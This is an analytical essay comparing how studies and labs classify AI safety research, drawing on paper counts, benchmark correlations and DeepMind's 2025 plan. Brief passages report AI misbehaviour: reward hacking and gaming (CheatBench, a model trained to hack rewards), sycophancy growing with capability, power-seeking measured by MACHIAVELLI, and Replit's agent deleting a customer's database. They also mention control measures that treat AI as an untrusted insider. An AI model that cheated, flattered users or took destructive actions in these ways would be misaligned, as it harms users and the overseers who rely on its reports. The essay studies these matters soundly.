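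Part of the rise in robustness and defence comes from Silva's definitions. Silva classes research on attacks as safety if the target is a large language model or an agent, but as reliability if it is a narrow image classifier. In 2020 most robustness research was about images, so Silva leaves it out. When researchers moved to attacking chatbots, similar work began to count as safety. The figures are good evidence that safety research moved to language models, but weaker evidence that researchers became more interested in robustness.

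The move Silva describes, from understanding models to attacking or constraining them, also depends on how the papers are grouped. The groups behind the 60% include "alignment training", which Silva files under capability control and which accounts for 398 of the 1,206 papers in those groups over the six years, or a third. Most of the earlier taxonomies would call that work alignment or specification, and many researchers would say it shapes what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

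### The same papers under three taxonomies

To compare how well the taxonomies divide real research, the table places Silva's seven largest subdomains, which cover 93% of the safety papers, in the closest category of each taxonomy.

| Silva's subdomain | Papers | DeepMind, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | Assurance | Monitoring | Development |
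| Red-teaming | 422 | Assurance or robustness | Robustness | Assessment or development |
| Alignment training | 398 | Specification | Alignment | Development |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | Robustness | Robustness | Development |
| Safeguards | 124 | Assurance or robustness | Monitoring or robustness | Development or control |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | Specification | Alignment | Development |
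| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | Assurance | Monitoring | Assessment |

The 2021 split divides these papers most evenly. Leaving out safeguards, which could be classified in more than one way, 39% of all the safety papers fall under monitoring, 25% under robustness and 23% under alignment. The Singapore Consensus puts at least 64% under development, and as many as 89% if red-teaming and safeguards also go there. A category that holds almost everything is little help for finding a paper, though the Consensus also has to cover work that seldom appears at these conferences, such as incident reporting.

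The 2021 result depends on a generous decision to count interpretability as monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left interpretability off their list of problems, and it fits under monitoring only because looking inside a model is one way to find hidden functions. Otherwise interpretability, the largest subject in the field with 35% of the papers, would have no heading.

The study counts no papers on systemic safety, but this is weak evidence about how much of that work exists. Silva had no subdomain for it, and the first model would probably have put a paper on detecting network intruders under general machine learning. Silva looked only for 19 subdomains, adapted from a 2025 list of research directions by Anthropic and from the 2025 Singapore Consensus, so the study can't show whether researchers would have divided their work that way if nobody had suggested it.

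Most of the subdomains are named after an activity or a property of a model, and the few named after a danger contain almost no papers. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together have 28 papers, or 1.3%. This count is not enough to support Silva's conclusion that the field's peer-reviewed research almost never addresses the catastrophes cited in its public case, because each paper had only one main subdomain. A paper on reading a model's internal activity counts as interpretability even if its purpose is to catch scheming. Companies also publish many of their dangerous-capability evaluations in system cards, which Silva did not collect. The count does show that conference papers describe their work by method much more than by threat, so an intervention-based taxonomy suits them better.

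It also shows that few safety papers study AI in use. About 94% of them rely on automated metrics and 38% analyse a model's internals, but only 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% from audits. Assurance work at these conferences therefore almost always studies models on their own, which supports Raji and Dobbe's complaint that safety research leaves out the organisations around a system.

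Silva's main finding is that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the definitions partly cause this result, because they send most research on social bias to ethics. A check that looks only at vocabulary avoids this problem, and it found that 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race, in any class, describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Sorting by intervention doesn't correct such an omission, because harms outside the field's boundary are never sorted.

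### What counts as safety

How a study defines safety research affects its counts more than how it divides the field into categories. Roytburg and Miller had studied many of the same conferences using a broader definition. According to Silva, that definition follows the 2021 paper and includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva matched 4,317 papers across the two studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics in a first pass.

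Roytburg and Miller found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers: 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The studies also differ in method. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed, while Silva's method would have put it in a single class.

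The broad definition suits somebody who wants to know how much research would make self-driving cars more dependable, and the narrow one suits somebody interested in the dangers of very capable models. But a claim such as "safety research has overtaken ethics research", which Silva makes for 2025, means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### The five problems of 2016 in later papers

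In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled risks and remedies separately, which allows a more direct test of the 2016 list. They started with the papers from *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research that also followed references to find newer work. Papers and preprints from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other sources brought the total to 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. One author read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three risk labels and up to three remedy labels.

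| Problem in 2016 | Closest risk labels | Closest remedy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | None on the safety list | None |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking and specification gaming: 97 | Accurate reward specification: 44; audits for reward hacking and hidden goals: 41 |
| Scalable oversight | None | Scalable oversight frameworks: 29 |
| Safe exploration | Unsafe exploration: 138 | Constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning: 97; hard constraints on actions and states: 41 |
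| Distributional shift | Unfamiliar inputs: 140; shifts in data: 119; drift in data: 100 | Generalisation to unfamiliar conditions: 217 |

Distributional shift and safe exploration, the two problems in the 2016 paper's third group, have the most papers. Both were already established subjects when Amodei and colleagues wrote their list, so the high counts may reflect older research in statistics and robotics more than the list's influence. Scalable oversight appears only as a remedy, which fits its later development as a family of methods rather than a kind of fault.

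The safety list has no label for side effects. The closest label, "side effects of greedy agent behavior", is on the list of ethics risks and has 13 papers. The collection ends in the month Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, so it covers the period when work on impact penalties had faded and research on destructive coding agents had barely begun.

These labels are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. "Constrained and risk-averse" reinforcement learning has 97 papers under capability containment, while "robust and risk-averse" reinforcement learning has 105 under robustness, and an annotator probably could not reliably tell them apart by reading an abstract. Adding the two figures could count some papers twice, because one paper can have both labels. The most common risk on the safety list, "suboptimal modeling choices", has 282 papers and could describe almost any machine-learning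 paper that improves on an earlier method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh randomised the order of papers and labels to reduce bias, but acknowledge that nobody labelled the papers independently as a check.

### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, dated January 2022 to July 2024, about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It puts each paper in the one category of 11 that fits it best.

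| Category | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% |
| Honest AI | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Unlearning | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0% |

These figures describe an earlier period. Each paper accounts for more than one percentage point, so the small categories are hard to compare. The list again mixes sorting rules, since unlearning is an intervention, power-seeking is a threat, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, are a research tool.

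The three studies give different shares for scalable oversight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's label covers at most 1.6% of their safety papers, and Silva's covers 5.2%. Delaney and colleagues have no separate category for it, but they group debate and AI feedback with ordinary training on human preferences, and the combined category accounts for 39%. The other two shares rise if they also include related kinds of training. Silva's rises to 23% with alignment training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's rises to at most 17% with their labels for reward models, preference learning, constitutional methods and training on human or AI feedback, since some papers may have several of these labels.

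The choice of category accounts for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The companies also have a commercial reason to improve human feedback, because they use it to train chatbots. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) also observe in *Safetywashing* that scalable oversight had become popular at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had attracted little interest among machine-learning researchers elsewhere.

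### Does a safety score measure safety?

A count of papers shows where the effort went but not whether it made AI safer. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues tested one way it might not have. A larger model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable in general. They call presenting that as progress on safety "safetywashing".

Their test has three steps. They first collected the scores of a set of language models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, each model's capability score is its entry in

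capability = B · PC₁

For the 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Somebody who knew only how capable these models were could predict most of the safety ranking.

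For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. They set the sign of every safety score so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that safety gets worse as capability rises.

| Area | Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
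| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models | 62.1% |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
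| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| Calibration | Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Calibration | Brier score | Confidence and accuracy together | 95.5% |

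The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on one general-knowledge benchmark. For most of the other benchmarks, training compute gave similar results to the capability score.

An area's name is a poor guide to whether its measures track general ability. In machine ethics, one measure has a very high correlation with general ability and another has a strongly negative one, because knowing what is right improves with general ability but acting on it doesn't necessarily. The two calibration measures are supposed to describe the same property, yet only one mostly tracks accuracy. Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments for and against each area and conclude that these arguments can't predict the correlations, so researchers have to measure them.

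The negative results may be the most useful. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, so ordinary progress was making the problem worse and somebody had to work on it directly. A low correlation proves little about a benchmark's quality, because one that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will often correlate by 30% or more in either direction, so the three bias results are compatible with no relationship.

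Ren and colleagues are harshest on scalable oversight, and their criticism is only partly fair. Oversight researchers use GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions, because a non-expert can't easily check the answers. In a debate experiment, researchers can keep the questions and models the same, change the method of supervision, and measure how much more accurate the judge becomes. The table instead compares models with each other. Ren and colleagues accept this kind of distinction for the Brier score, which they say can isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model. Their criticism holds against anyone who reports a higher GPQA score as progress on safety. It is weaker against debate itself, though they also argue that existing evaluations of oversight don't separate it from general skill at answering questions.

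Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations could differ for current models. The closest thing to a replication is the 2025 honesty benchmark MASK, on which larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Ren and colleagues were looking for this kind of separation, but several of them also worked on MASK, so it isn't an independent check.

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are measurably separate from general ability. That would simplify the field, but it would exclude some things that make AI safer. They note, for example, that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Their best defence is that companies will improve general ability anyway, so safety researchers do more good elsewhere. This is a reason to prioritize other work, but it doesn't show that the excluded work has nothing to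 do with safety.

### DeepMind's teams and its 2025 plan

DeepMind published the division into specification, robustness and assurance, but doesn't seem to have organised its staff that way. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with Kohli, who led one of two "sister teams" that worked on safety and shared techniques. Kohli's team worked on problems that machine learning already had, and the other, the technical AGI safety team, worked on problems expected within a few years as systems became much more powerful.

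Kohli's team did work that cut across the categories, as its research on bugs showed. Kohli thought safety was not really separate from the rest of machine learning, since every practitioner should ask whether a system will generalise. If he is right, any count of safety papers will miss much of the relevant work, because the people doing it regard it as ordinary engineering.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan starts instead from misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues chose these broad areas over concrete dangers such as cyberattacks. The older categories reappear as subdivisions of these areas.

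| 2018 category | Where similar work appears in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Specification | Misalignment: better oversight, and using that oversight to guide the model's behaviour |
| Robustness | Misalignment: training a model to behave well in situations nobody supervised. Misuse: resisting jailbreaks |
| Assurance | Misuse: stress tests and safety cases. Misalignment: evaluations, with interpretability as an aid to other methods |

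"Assurance" is still the name of a step in the defence against misuse. Once safeguards are in place, a separate team tries to break them. Because a real attacker might put in more effort, the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. The results support a safety case that either the model isn't capable of causing the harm, or it is capable but testers found the safeguards strong enough. "Assurance" covers both kinds of case, although the first relies on tests of the model and the second on tests of its defences.

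The plan also includes something close to systemic safety, which DeepMind's 2018 categories lacked. Under misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

More surprisingly, the plan leaves out mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing it, because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing and engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. Their example is an agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, which closely resembles the overloaded power grid that Amodei and colleagues used to illustrate distributional shift. Much of the accident research of 2016 would now fall in an area that a leading laboratory has set aside, at least in its plan for severe harm. One of the plan's four suggested remedies for mistakes is to make AI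 more capable, which is the kind of safety gain that Ren and colleagues want to exclude.

Shah and colleagues favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods, partly because they consider it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030. This puts monitoring and better feedback ahead of a complete mathematical guarantee of safety, whichever heading the work appears under.

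### Threats for decisions, methods for research

Other companies also combine the two ways of sorting. Many leading developers publish a safety framework that states when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. According to Silva, these frameworks differ in name and structure but focus on the same three threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Under its framework, Google DeepMind tests whether a model can cause harm, and adds security and limits on use if it can.

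Such decisions are naturally organised by threat. A company has to decide whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, and knowing that it has 40 people working on robustness doesn't help it decide. The company also needs a list of methods to organise its research, because one monitoring team can help guard against all three threats. Anthropic's framework and its list of recommended research directions are therefore compatible, although one divides safety by threat and the other by method.

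A harm that isn't on a framework's list of threats doesn't trigger any safeguards. Silva points out that most frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

### Where the names from 2021 went

The four headings of the 2021 paper are hard to find in later programmes. "Robustness" is the only one that the Center for AI Safety uses to label its technical papers. The Center's other labels mix interventions ("Unlearning"), threats ("Biosecurity") and kinds of product ("Benchmarks"). Three papers are labelled "Capability Benchmark" and may fit none of the four headings. The Center's September 2026 benchmark, CheatBench, measures how often agents cheat when honest work is difficult. The 2021 paper's term for this would have been proxy gaming,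 but the Center now calls it reward gaming and gives the paper no subject label.

"ML safety" lasted longer as a name for the whole field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew some of their papers from ML safety workshops held between 2022 and 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roytburg and Miller defined safety just as broadly.

The term "systemic safety" is also still used, but with a wider meaning than in 2021. Delaney and colleagues define it as reducing risks through the contexts in which AI systems operate, and cite the UK's AI institute for this sense. A hospital's rules for checking an AI diagnosis would count under this definition but not under the earlier one. Delaney and colleagues left the category out of their survey because it is not about developing the AI system itself.

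### What companies leave to others

Delaney and colleagues wrote their survey partly for funders, who might otherwise pay for research that companies would do anyway. They took their categories from existing agendas, including the lists of 2016 and 2021 and one from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A list of threats would have been less useful to funders. All three companies worry about misaligned AI, so a funder who knew only that could not tell which approaches lacked money.

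Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives each company might have to do each kind of research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, offers the third incentive because it also made chatbots more helpful. Companies may also have good reason to keep some research secret, since a detailed account of a defence can help an attacker. They may therefore be working in a category even if they have published no papers on it.

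They expected model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside support. The conference record up to 2025 fits the first two predictions. Among the 2,182 papers, Silva found 3 on model organisms and 19 on multi-agent safety. But since then, Anthropic has trained a model to hack its rewards to study how misalignment spreads, which is effectively a model organism, and several studies of agent teams appeared in 2026.

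There were no company papers on control either, but Delaney and colleagues did not list it among the three subjects that companies would probably continue to neglect. That judgement held up well, since less than a year later Google DeepMind's plan made control its second line of defence against misalignment. The plan includes access limits and monitoring that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.
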